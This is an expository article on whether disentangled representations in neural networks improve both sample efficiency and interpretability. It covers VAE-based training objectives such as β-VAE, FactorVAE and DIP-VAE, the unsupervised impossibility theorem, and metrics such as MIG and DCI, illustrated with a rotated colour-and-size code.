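# Whether disentangled representations make models both more sample-efficient and more interpretable

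## The claim that one property brings two benefits

In a disentangled representation, a machine-learning model stores each independent feature of its data separately. A model that processes pictures of objects might store colour in one number, size in another and position in two more. Researchers have pursued such representations since the late 1980s, mostly with neural networks, and have given two main reasons. A model with separated features should need fewer examples to learn a new task, and people should be able to see what it has stored and change it. Many papers give both reasons in the same sentence, as though any representation that provides one benefit must provide the other. This has to be tested, and the answer depends on some definitions that the literature has not always distinguished.

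### Codes, factors and the two benefits

An encoder is a network that turns an input, such as a 64-by-64-pixel image, into a much shorter list of numbers. This list is the input's representation, or code, and each number in it is one dimension. Often a second network, the decoder, turns the code back into an image. A factor of variation is an independent way in which the inputs differ, such as colour, size or the angle of the light. Informativeness is how accurately one can recover the factors from the whole code, regardless of which dimensions encode them.

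A code is disentangled, or axis-aligned, when it is both modular, meaning each number (dimension) carries one factor, and compact, meaning each factor is carried by one or a few numbers. A code that uses two numbers for hue, because hue is circular, and one for size is fully modular but a little less compact than a code with one number per factor.

Engineers commonly freeze a trained encoder and train a small model on its codes for a later job, called a downstream task, such as sorting ripe fruit from unripe. The small model is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer labelled examples to reach a given accuracy.

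Interpretability here means that a person can tell what a part of a code stands for (read it) and can change that part and foresee the effect (edit it). Whitney (2016), in the MIT master's thesis *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, similarly asked that people be able to predict how a change in the world would alter the code and how a change in the code would alter the world. Whitney's example is a person picturing how a scene would look after a chair in it turns 90 degrees.

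### The same objects in two codes

Suppose objects vary only in colour *c*, from blue (−1) to red (+1), and size *s*, from small (−1) to large (+1). One encoder produces the aligned code, (*c*, *s*). Another produces the rotated code, ((*c*+*s*)/√2, (*c*−*s*)/√2), which is the aligned code with its axes turned by 45 degrees and one axis flipped. The flip makes no difference here.

A red object of middling size has the aligned code (1, 0) and the rotated code (0.71, 0.71). A large object of middling colour has the aligned code (0, 1) and the rotated code (0.71, −0.71). The two codes are equally informative, because adding the two rotated numbers and dividing by √2 gives *c*, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives *s*. The rotation also preserves the distances between objects. But each number in the rotated code mixes colour with size, and recovering either factor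 takes both numbers, so the rotated code is neither modular nor compact.

The rotated code can still be written as *c*·(1, 1)/√2 + *s*·(1, −1)/√2, a colour vector plus a size vector. A code is linearly factored if it is a sum of one vector per factor value, whatever the choice of axes. Every perfectly modular code, including the aligned one, is linearly factored, but the rotated code is linearly factored without being modular. Axis alignment is therefore the stricter property, and much of the dispute over disentanglement is about whether the extra strictness has any benefit.

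The rotation clearly matters to a person who looks at single numbers. A value of 0.71 in the first place of the rotated code could mean a red object, a large one, or one with half of each property. If the person raises that number by 0.5 and decodes the result, the object becomes both redder and larger. Someone who knows the colour vector can still change the colour alone by adding equal amounts to both numbers, so editing requires a known direction, but that direction need not be an axis. A small model that learns to pick out red objects needs a weight on one number of the aligned code and on both numbers of the rotated code. Whether the second weight requires more examples depends on the kind of learner.

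### How two promises became one claim

The claimed benefit for learning is the older of the two. *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* (Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison, 1989) starts from the problem of deciding whether a sensory event reliably predicts reward or punishment, which requires knowing how often the event happens anyway. If the elements of a code are statistically independent, the frequency of any combination follows from the frequencies of the elements. For example, if half of all objects are red, a tenth are large, and the two properties are independent, then one in twenty objects is both, with no need to count the large red ones separately. With twenty independent yes-or-no elements, twenty stored frequencies are enough to calculate the frequencies of more than a million combinations. *Unsupervised Learning* (Barlow, 1989) argues that independent elements therefore make it possible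 to form associations with logical functions of the elements as well as with the elements themselves.

*Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (Schmidhuber, 1992) proposed a way to train networks to find factorial codes, which are codes with independent elements. Each unit of the code has a companion network that learns to predict the unit's value from the other units, while the unit is trained to take values that the companion cannot predict. Schmidhuber listed four advantages of factorial codes: they help to divide an input into its parts, speed up supervised learning, favour simple codes, and expose new associations. He did not list being easier for people to read. He argued that learning is faster because, when the inputs of a linear network are uncorrelated, its error has no cross-terms between the weights (the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, is diagonal),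 which permits faster training methods.

The property in all these arguments is independence, which is not the same as alignment. If colour and size follow independent bell curves of equal width, the two numbers of the rotated code are also independent, so the rotated code is as good a factorial code as the aligned one. With other distributions, the rotated numbers are dependent. For example, if colour and size are spread evenly between −1 and +1, the first rotated number can reach its maximum of √2 only for the reddest and largest object, and the second must then be zero.

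Hinton and Sejnowski (1999), in *Unsupervised learning*, also gave an early argument for separating the encoder from the downstream learner. They imagined a network with about 10<sup>14</sup> parameters that lives for about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds. To make use of the network's capacity, a teacher would have to supply at least 10<sup>5</sup> bits per second. No such teacher is apparent, but sensory input does contain that much information. They therefore suggested that unsupervised learning, which works without labels, should extract the underlying causes of the input, and that a separate learner should use those causes to choose responses.

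Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) made disentangling a goal for deep learning in *Representation Learning*. They argued that each task depends on some subset of the factors and that these subsets overlap, so examples gathered for one task help with another. They contrasted disentangling with invariance, which discards whatever is irrelevant to the current task. Since future tasks are uncertain, they advised separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. Bengio stated the promise about examples most directly in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), where he wrote that a new supervised task becomes much easier because the learner can focus on the relevant parts of the code. As evidence, he cited an artificial task that every black-box learner he and Gulcehre tried had failed to learn, but that became feasible with a completely disentangled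 input. His definition, however, is looser than axis alignment. Its main requirement is that a simple transformation, such as a linear one, can recover the factors, and the rotated code meets it. The transformation should "ideally" draw on only a few elements, but this is not required.

*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) gave interpretability equal weight with faster learning. Its method modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses inputs into a noisy code and reconstructs them from it. Higgins and colleagues defined a disentangled representation as one in which single units respond to single factors and are relatively insensitive to the others. They claimed that such representations would be interpretable, speed up learning through reuse, and handle new data by recombining known factors. In their example, a simulator that draws small green apples can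 also draw small red ones and big green ones, and a classifier that relies on shape still works when colour and size change.

Their argument for interpretability is less clear than the definition. They reasoned that separate units allow accurate classification with very simple linear classifiers, "hence providing interpretability". But a linear classifier finds colour in the rotated code just as well, by adding the two numbers. They also remarked that standard methods for finding independent components generally yield codes that do not line up with the factors, and that such codes may lack interpretability. Only this second argument concerns alignment and what a person sees in a single number.

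Two years later, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) listed the benefits claimed for disentanglement, including interpretable structure and usefulness for learning from few examples. Across more than 12,000 trained models, it found no sign that greater disentanglement reduced the number of examples a downstream task needs. It also proved that learning disentangled representations from unlabelled data requires built-in assumptions, and found that measures of disentanglement only partly agree. The joint claim still appears in later work. *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (2026), a paper on agents that learn by trial and error, claims that representations that follow the symmetries of an environment improve both sample efficiency and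 interpretability.

### Image sets with known factors

Most tests of the claim use artificial images, because in photographs nobody knows the full list of factors. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains white squares, ellipses and hearts on a black background, in 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, with one image for each combination, 737,280 in all. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018), usually known as 3DShapes, does the same for a solid object in a room, with 10 hues each for floor, wall and object, 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 orientations, 480,000 images in all.

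When the factors are known, an experimenter can check whether a number in the code changes with size but not with position. The experimenter can also create downstream tasks with correct labels for every image, and can withhold chosen combinations, such as all the large hearts, to test how a model handles them later. Higgins and colleagues used known factors to score codes, using pairs of images that share the value of one factor and vary randomly in the others.

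Each combination of factors occurs once in these datasets, so the factors are independent by construction, which they seldom are outside the laboratory. dSprites has no noise, and Locatello and colleagues added versions with random colours, noisy backgrounds and backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*. The makers of both datasets also chose factors they had names for, so a code that matches the data's true structure will match human vocabulary as well. Results on these datasets could therefore make the two benefits look more closely linked than they are.

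### What it would mean to share a cause

Two benefits share a cause if a single change to the representation increases both. Even if models with more disentangled representations tend to learn from fewer examples and to be easier to interpret, the correlation does not establish a shared cause, because those models may differ in other ways too. At least three explanations fit such a correlation.

The simplest explanation is that both benefits come from the alignment of the code's axes with the factors. One can test this by rotating a code and changing nothing else, which removes the alignment but preserves information, distances and linear structure. If alignment is the cause, the downstream learner should then need more examples, people should read and edit the code less well, and reversing the rotation should undo both effects. Comparing separately trained models gives much weaker evidence,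 because the model with the more aligned code may simply hold more information about the factors.

Alternatively, some third property, such as informativeness or linear factoring, may produce both benefits and, as a side effect, alignment. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks trained on atomic structures, gives some reason to take this idea seriously. It measured how much of a structure's geometry a linear read-out could recover. With 50 labelled examples, the read-out from a network called PaiNN explained 0.296 of the variation, more than the 0.262 that the read-out from another, SchNet, explained with 2,000. Linear access of this kind does not require any single number in the code to stand for anything. However, the two networks also differ in architecture, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the layout of the code.

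A more ambitious candidate is the organisation of the whole network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of small networks that draw the same image, such as a skull. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a system in which people breed images by selection over many generations. The other learned to copy the finished image by ordinary gradient training. The two networks differ internally. In the Picbreeder networks, neurons often correspond to recognisable parts of the picture, and changing one weight smoothly opens the skull's mouth. In the copies, comparable changes tend to distort the image. Kumar and colleagues call the better organisation a unified factored representation, meaning that each regularity has one mechanism (unified) and independent features stay apart (factored). They argue that it should help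 generalisation, creativity and learning.

Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested part of this claim in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They repeatedly retrained networks on one region of the input, towards a variation of the target and back, and measured the damage elsewhere. The unified factored networks forgot substantially less, provided that the variation suited their organisation and the step was not too large. Fresh networks trained to imitate the good internal organisation also forgot less, which is better evidence that the organisation causes the resistance than a comparison of ready-made networks. But resisting forgetting is not the same as learning from few examples. These networks also combine unity with factoring, and people selected the Picbreeder images by eye, which may itself favour legible parts.

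To support the claim that a third property causes both benefits, an experiment would have to hold that property fixed and show that alignment then makes no further difference. If the property is informativeness or linear factoring, the same rotation test applies, but with the opposite prediction, that both benefits should survive the rotation. If the property is the organisation of the whole network, researchers would have to build networks with aligned codes and poor organisation, and find that they lack both benefits.

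Finally, each benefit may have its own cause. Sample efficiency would then depend on how well the code suits the task and the learner, and readability on how well it matches human concepts. If the downstream task is to predict a price that depends on *c*+*s*, the rotated code is better because it holds that sum in a single number, but the aligned code is still easier to read. Whitney treated disentangled, interpretable and reusable as separate goals for this sort of reason. He suggested that the best single variable for predicting share prices might be a complicated blend of news, consumer confidence and expected interest rates. That blend could be the truest independent factor in the data and still be harder to understand than three separate variables with familiar names.

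A double dissociation, in which one change improves learning without affecting readability and another does the reverse, would be evidence for separate causes. Each account could also be partly right. Rotating a representation makes its individual numbers hard to read, but a person who knows the colour vector can still edit colour. Alignment might therefore matter for reading, while linear factoring is enough for editing and perhaps for learning too.

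## How models are trained to separate factors

Most methods for separating factors without labels start from the variational autoencoder and alter one part of its training objective.

### The VAE objective and the weight β

For each code dimension, a VAE's encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and the code *z* is a random draw from the bell curves that these numbers describe. The decoder has to rebuild the image *x* from this noisy draw. Training maximises

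E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The reconstruction term, E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)], is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. The other term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the encoder's distribution for this image, *q*(*z*|*x*), with a fixed prior, *p*(*z*), usually independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1.

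With these choices, each dimension adds ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1) to the KL term. A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds nothing, but it holds only noise. If μ = 1, the dimension adds 0.82 at σ = 0.5 and 2.31 at σ = 0.1, so the encoder benefits from being precise only where this improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the larger KL term. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, observed that training soon splits the dimensions into active ones with very little noise and passive ones that the decoder ignores. This is why a VAE with ten dimensions may use only five or six of them.

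β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a weight β greater than 1. In the example above, reducing the noise from 0.5 to 0.1 is worthwhile in an ordinary VAE if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 1.49. With β = 4 the improvement must exceed 5.96. Fine details seldom earn that much, so the encoder drops them and the images come out blurred. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) attributes the trade-off between reconstruction and disentangling to this loss of information in the bottleneck.

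### What each variant penalises

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the KL term, averaged over a data set, is the sum of three quantities:

- The mutual information between input and code, which is how much the code reveals about which image produced it.
- The total correlation, which is the divergence between the joint distribution of the code's numbers and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is zero only for a factorial code.
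- The per-dimension divergence, which is how far the overall distribution of each single number lies from its prior.

β-VAE raises the price of all three, although only total correlation concerns the relation between dimensions. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, located the cost in reconstruction quality in the mutual information, since penalising it removes information about the image. Their FactorVAE leaves the VAE objective as it is and adds a separate penalty, with weight γ, on total correlation. Computing total correlation exactly would take a pass through the whole data set at every step, so they train a second network to tell real codes from codes whose numbers they have shuffled between images. If the network cannot tell them apart, the numbers are independent. β-TCVAE, from Chen and colleagues, has an equivalent objective but estimates total correlation from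 each training batch, without a second network.

AnnealedVAE, as described in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), penalises the distance between the KL term and a target C that rises from zero during training. While C is small, the code can hold only the factor that most reduces the reconstruction error, and further factors enter as C grows. *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017) introduced DIP-VAE, which adds a penalty weighted by λ on the distance between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. In practice the method matches only covariances, so it removes linear dependence between dimensions but may leave other kinds.

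| Method | Weight on mutual information | Weight on total correlation | Weight on per-dimension divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | β | β | β |
| AnnealedVAE | γ × the distance of the three terms' sum from C | same | same |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |
| DIP-VAE | 1 | 1 + λ, through covariances only | 1 + λ, through covariances only |

The narrower penalty gives a better trade-off between reconstruction and disentanglement. On dSprites, at a reconstruction error of about 45 for both methods, Kim and Mnih measured a mean disentanglement score of about 0.82 for FactorVAE and 0.73 for β-VAE. On 3DShapes, the best mean scores were similar, and FactorVAE's reconstruction error was slightly lower (3515 against 3570). But they warned that low total correlation is not enough for disentanglement, because a code that ignores the image has a total correlation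 of zero.

Whether to penalize the mutual information is less clear. When Chen and colleagues removed it from the objective, their results hardly changed, and *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still describes its role as controversial. This family of methods remains in use. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) combines the β weight, the total correlation penalty and the rising target C in a single loss that includes the VAE, β-VAE and FactorVAE as special cases.

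### Why the code lines up with particular axes

None of these penalties obviously favours the aligned code over the rotated one. If the factors are Gaussian with equal variance, the dimensions of both codes are independent, so both codes have zero total correlation. Rolínek and colleagues proved more generally that if the prior is rotationally symmetric, as the standard one is, rotating the encoder's output and having the decoder undo the rotation leaves the whole objective unchanged.

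In an actual VAE, however, the encoder's noise is diagonal, meaning that the noise in each code number is independent of the noise in the others. Engineers adopted this restriction to reduce computation, but it also breaks the symmetry because the noise can no longer rotate with the code.

Rolínek and colleagues illustrated the effect with a decoder that turns two code numbers, *x* and *y*, into three outputs: 4*x* + *y*, −3*x* + *y* and 5*x* − *y*. The expected squared error is 50 times the variance of the noise in *x* (since 4² + 3² + 5² = 50) plus 3 times the variance of the noise in *y*. For a fixed KL penalty, the product of the two variances is fixed, so the encoder can make *x* more precise by making *y* less precise. The lowest possible error is then 24.5, in units set by the KL penalty. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the multipliers are 30.5 and 22.5 instead of 50 and 3. Because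 they are nearly equal, trading precision between the two numbers helps little, and the lowest possible error is 52.4. The VAE objective therefore strongly favors the original axes.

The starting axes are not quite the best. Turning the code about five degrees from them makes the effects of the two numbers on the output exactly perpendicular and lowers the error to 23.2. Diagonal noise therefore favours code numbers with perpendicular effects on the image, and these match the true factors only if the factors' own effects are perpendicular and differ in strength. If colour and size changed the image equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, every rotation would give the same error, and training would not favour the aligned code.

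As expected, removing the restriction to diagonal noise reduces disentanglement. Rolínek and colleagues trained β-VAEs on dSprites with diagonal noise and with noise free to take any orientation. Disentanglement, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.33 with diagonal noise and 0.12 without it, compared with 0.09 for an autoencoder with no noise. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, replaced the diagonal noise with a flexible learned distribution and kept everything else the same. One standard score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes. They also pointed out that normalizing flows, which are invertible networks trained to model the distribution of data, have the same total correlation penalty as VAEs but do not generally produce disentangled codes.

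This counts against Chen and colleagues' explanation that β-VAE works because it penalizes total correlation. They found that β-TCVAE models with lower total correlation scored better, but all of those models had diagonal noise. The penalty may well help once something else has fixed the axes.

*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) gives an exact relation between the encoder's noise and the derivatives of the decoder, which earlier analyses had only approximated. The relation holds on average over the region of code space that the noise around each image covers. A larger β widens those regions, so the pressure towards perpendicular effects acts over more of the space. That would explain why β helps, and the fact that the relation holds only on average would explain why β does not help reliably. Allen also lowered β from 1 to 0.001 during training and obtained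 sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement on dSprites, so the loss of image quality may be partly avoidable.

Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, analysed an idealised VAE in which every class of data is a single prototype. The shape of the encoder's noise can align the regions that the classes occupy with the latent axes, but this alignment does not by itself imply that the axes correspond to separate physical factors. With too few dimensions, the code may discard some factors or combine several into one.

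### The impossibility theorem

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues concerns what one can learn in principle from unlabelled data. Any two or more independent factors can be re-coded in infinitely many ways so that every new number depends on every old factor, but the new numbers have the same joint distribution as the old ones. A decoder that first undoes the re-coding produces the same images with the same frequencies.

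The rotated code is the simplest case. Suppose colour and size follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. An object's probability density then depends only on *c*² + *s*², its squared distance from the average object, which rotation does not change. A red object of average size has the code (1, 0) in one model and (0.71, 0.71) in the other, but every object has the same density in both. Both models therefore fit any collection of images equally well, however large, and no one can tell from the images alone whether the world varies in colour and size or in "red and large" and "red and small".

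Factors that don't follow a bell curve can also be mixed without changing their overall distribution. If two independent factors are spread evenly between −1 and +1, a plain rotation changes the distribution, but stretching each factor into a bell curve, rotating the pair, and then reversing the stretch preserves it. With a 45-degree rotation, an object with colour 0.5 and size 0 gets the code (0.37, 0.37), and the new codes fill the square as evenly as the old ones did.

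The theorem does not rule out the partial success of VAEs, because it does not cover what happens under further assumptions, or inductive biases. Locatello and colleagues stressed that the model needs such a bias and the data must match it. A VAE's diagonal noise is a bias in the model, and it helps separate factors when they change the image in perpendicular directions and by different amounts.

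### Seeds, settings and the choice of a model

To test how well the biases of existing methods work, Locatello and colleagues trained β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE on seven data sets, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. A random seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the training images, neither of which should affect the results. They used the same network architecture throughout and scored every model with six measures of disentanglement.

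On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one, and no method was consistently best. Scores also varied widely in more recent experiments. Ten β-VAE runs by Simon and colleagues on 3DShapes averaged 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.30.

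An unreliable method would still be usable if researchers could recognise its good runs. Locatello and colleagues tried to do so with quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term and the total correlation, but found no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. They also tried reusing settings that had scored well elsewhere. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed, 59.3% when the data set changed, and 54.9%, little better than chance, when both the data set and the measure changed.

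The penalties apply to the noisy codes that the decoder receives, and they reduced the total correlation of those codes. But downstream models normally use the encoder's means, whose total correlation generally rose as the penalty grew stronger. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the covariances of the means directly.

This makes it hard to judge from comparisons between already trained models whether the two benefits share a cause. Many of the models in the study were not well disentangled, and Locatello and colleagues cautioned that their negative result on sample efficiency might change with models trained on labels.

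### Information and assumptions that fix the axes

They recommended leaving the purely unlabelled setting and named grouped images, interaction with an environment, and the order of events in time as promising sources of information. Grouping works because most changes in the world affect few factors. Suppose a training set contains pairs of images that show objects of the same size but different colours. The two images differ in one number in the aligned code and in both numbers in the rotated code. A rule that paired codes should differ in as few numbers as possible therefore selects the aligned code, even if nobody has said which factor changed. This assumes that somebody can supply such pairs and that the pairs vary the factors separately. If colour and size changed together in every pair, the rule would favour a single number for the combination.

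An agent that can act can produce its own informative pairs. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) takes the ratio of each possible next image's probability after an action to its probability if the agent does nothing. Factors that the action leaves alone contribute equally to both probabilities and cancel, as does the unknown process that turns factors into pixels. The remaining ratio depends only on the factor that the action changed. A classifier learns this ratio by learning to tell the two cases apart, and the encoder is trained along with it. The method recovered the controllable factors from pixels in three small grid worlds and did better than the existing methods it was compared with.

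The approach needs a "do nothing" action and, for each factor, an action that affects it separately from the others. It cannot find factors outside the agent's control, such as the weight of a lamp that has only power and colour switches. The proof also assumes that the learned solution is sparse, and Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues only conjecture that their training produces such solutions.

The most direct remedy is to label a few examples. If the uncertainty is only a rotation, one labelled object, such as one with colour 1, size 0 and code (0.71, 0.71), is enough to find the angle. This leaves open only whether large objects have positive or negative values, which is harmless. A bent re-coding takes more labels because they must fix it in many places. This approach assumes that people already know the factors and can name them. Because the labels put human concepts into the code, a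 readable code after such training is weak evidence that separation by itself makes codes readable. Labels for downstream tasks can also constrain the axes, if there are many tasks or if each may use only a few of the code's numbers.

Discretising the code requires no labels, but it assumes that the factors fall on a grid. If colour and size each take the values −1, 0 and 1, each number in the aligned code takes three values, while each number in the rotated code takes five. A model limited to three values per dimension can therefore store the aligned code exactly, but not the rotated one. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) restricted all dimensions to one shared set of values and penalised dependence between dimensions. On Isaac3D, a set of artificial 3D scenes, changing one number in this code altered a single factor more consistently than in FactorVAE.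 On MPI3D, which shows a robotic arm, the factors remained hard to separate.

Other researchers look for assumptions about how factors act on the data that make the right code unique, or identifiable, without labels. In late 2025, *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* still described this as an open challenge for causally related factors. Simon and colleagues (2026) prove such a result, though their method does not recover which factor causes which. They assume that the factors change the data in perpendicular directions at every point, that the interactions between factors meet a technical condition, and that every combination of factor values can occur. The factors may be correlated, as altitude and temperature are, as long as every combination remains possible, such as a heated room on a mountain. The assumption about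 combinations rules out some codes that the assumption about directions would allow. For instance, the position of a ball on a rectangular field can be described by length and width or by distance and angle from the centre. Both pairs of factors act in perpendicular directions, but only length and width can occur in every combination, because the greatest distances exist only towards the corners.

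In an experiment on 720 normalizing flows with three, six or nine factors, flows trained to give the factors perpendicular effects often recovered them almost perfectly, whether the factors were independent or correlated. Flows trained without this constraint fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors. The data were artificial, however, and were generated to satisfy the assumptions.

The result is better read as an example of what the impossibility theorem requires, a bias in the model and data that match that bias, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to the theorem. It also leaves the original example unsolved. If colour and size follow bell curves and affect the image equally strongly in perpendicular directions, the two numbers of the rotated code do too. Simon and colleagues exclude this case by allowing at most one of the independent factors to follow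 a bell curve. Allen's result covers bell curves but excludes it by requiring the factors to differ in their effects.

Whether real factors act in perpendicular directions depends partly on how one describes them. Take a white square on a black background, and let its factors be the position of its centre and its width. Moving it to the right lights up a strip on the right and darkens one on the left, while widening it lights up both strips. Multiplying these two changes pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives zero, so they are perpendicular. If the factors are instead the position of its left edge and its width, widening lights up only the strip on the right, which moving the square also lights up, so the changes are not perpendicular. People use both descriptions, but a method that relies on perpendicular effects will find only the first.

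## How the separation of factors is measured

Researchers use scores, most of which run from 0 to 1, to judge how well a code separates factors. Some scores measure modularity (whether each number in the code depends on only one factor) and others measure compactness (whether each factor affects only a few numbers), although a disentangled code needs both.

### Scores that hold one factor fixed

Higgins and colleagues introduced the BetaVAE score along with β-VAE. The tester picks a factor at random, such as size, and draws two batches of 64 images that all share one size and vary randomly in everything else. The encoder turns each image into a code, which is a list of numbers. The tester pairs each code in the first batch with one in the second, takes the absolute difference between the two codes at each position in the list, and averages these differences over the 64 pairs. A linear classifier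 then predicts from the averages which factor the tester fixed, and the score is its accuracy on new trials.

In the aligned code of colour and size, fixing size makes the second difference zero, so the classifier is always right. In the rotated code, fixing either factor leaves equal differences in both numbers. If colour and size vary over the same range, the classifier does no better than chance and scores 0.5. But if size varies over twice the range of colour, fixing colour leaves large differences and fixing size leaves small ones. The classifier can then identify the fixed factor from the amount of change alone, so a thoroughly mixed code scores close to 1. A code that stores colour and omits size also scores 1, because the colour number varies only when the tester has fixed size.

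Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score to remove some of these problems. The tester draws a batch of 64 images that share the value of one factor, computes each code number's variance within the batch as a fraction of its variance over the whole data set, and picks the number with the smallest fraction. After many trials, each number is assigned the factor that was most often shared when that number was picked. The score is the accuracy of these assignments on new trials. The rotated code scores 0.5 whatever the ranges, because its two fractions are always equal. The colour-only code also scores 0.5, because its one number can be assigned only one of the two factors. The lowest likely score is chance accuracy, which is 0.5 with two factors and 0.2 with five.

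Both scores reward modularity. If two numbers in the code encode only hue, the FactorVAE score does not drop, because either number can indicate hue. The interventional robustness score (IRS) also rewards modularity, but it measures how much each number changes when one factor stays fixed and the others vary.

### Scores that start from a table

Other scores need only labelled images, and the tester doesn't have to control which factor stays fixed. The tester estimates how strongly each code number is related to each factor, puts the results in a table, and reduces the table to a single score.

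For the mutual information gap (MIG), from Chen and colleagues, the entries are mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The formula is

MIG = (1/*K*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> [*I*<sub>1</sub>(*k*) − *I*<sub>2</sub>(*k*)] / *H*(*k*),

where *K* is the number of factors, *H*(*k*) is the entropy of factor *k* (the bits needed to specify its value), and *I*<sub>1</sub>(*k*) and *I*<sub>2</sub>(*k*) are the highest and second-highest mutual information that any code number has with that factor. Locatello and colleagues estimated these quantities by sorting the values of each number from 10,000 images into 20 bins.

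Suppose colour and size are independent and each takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, so each has an entropy of log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.58 bits. In the aligned code, the first number carries all 1.58 bits about colour and the second carries none. The reverse is true for size, so MIG is 1. In the rotated code, the first number depends on *c* + *s* and the second on *c* − *s*. Each carries 0.61 bits about colour and 0.61 bits about size, so the gap is zero for both factors and MIG is 0.

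The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score uses the same kind of gap, but replaces mutual information with how well each number in the code predicts the factor. For a numerical factor, this is R², the share of the factor's variance that a linear regression on that number alone explains. For colour, the two values are 1 and 0 in the aligned code, a gap of 1, and 0.5 and 0.5 in the rotated code, a gap of 0.

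Eastwood and Williams proposed three separate scores in 2018, under the name disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). The tester trains a model, or probe, to predict each factor from the whole code, and records the importance *R*<sub>*ij*</sub> of number *i* in predicting factor *j*. Dividing each entry by the total for its number gives shares *p*<sub>*ij*</sub> that add up to 1. The disentanglement of number *i* is

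*D*<sub>*i*</sub> = 1 − *H*(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>) / log *K*,

where *H*(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the entropy of the shares. It is 1 if the number helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score is an average in which each number counts in proportion to its total importance. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor, to see whether its importance is concentrated in one number. Informativeness is the accuracy of the probe.

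In the aligned code, each number matters for only one factor, so disentanglement and completeness are both 1. In the rotated code, both numbers matter equally for both factors. The importance shares are ½ and ½, with entropy log 2, so both scores are 1 − (log 2 / log 2) = 0. Informativeness is still 1, because a linear probe can undo the rotation and recover both factors exactly.

Modularity and compactness agree on the aligned and rotated codes, which are extreme cases. The table adds a third code, in which one number holds 3*c* + *s* and the other is constant. With three values per factor, 3*c* + *s* takes nine values, one for each kind of object, so a single number holds both factors. This code is perfectly compact but not at all modular. Ridgeway and Mozer's Modularity score uses the same entries as MIG but compares the factors within each number.

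| Score | Property rewarded | Aligned code | Rotated code | 3*c* + *s* in one number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | modularity | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| FactorVAE | modularity | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Modularity | modularity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | modularity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MIG | compactness | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SAP | compactness | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| DCI completeness | compactness | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DCI informativeness (nonlinear probe) | neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

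This third code has the maximum MIG, although changing colour in it requires calculating how far to move the number. Another code stores hue in two numbers, as the sine and cosine of an angle, and size in a third. Its DCI disentanglement is 1, but its MIG is only 0.5 because the two hue numbers are equally informative, which makes the gap for hue zero.

### How far the scores agree

Locatello and colleagues compared six scores on their trained VAEs by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two scores order the same models. All the scores except Modularity correlated strongly with one another on dSprites and two of its variants (random colours and backgrounds from *The Scream*), but only mildly on the other data sets. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores were closely correlated, as were MIG and DCI disentanglement.

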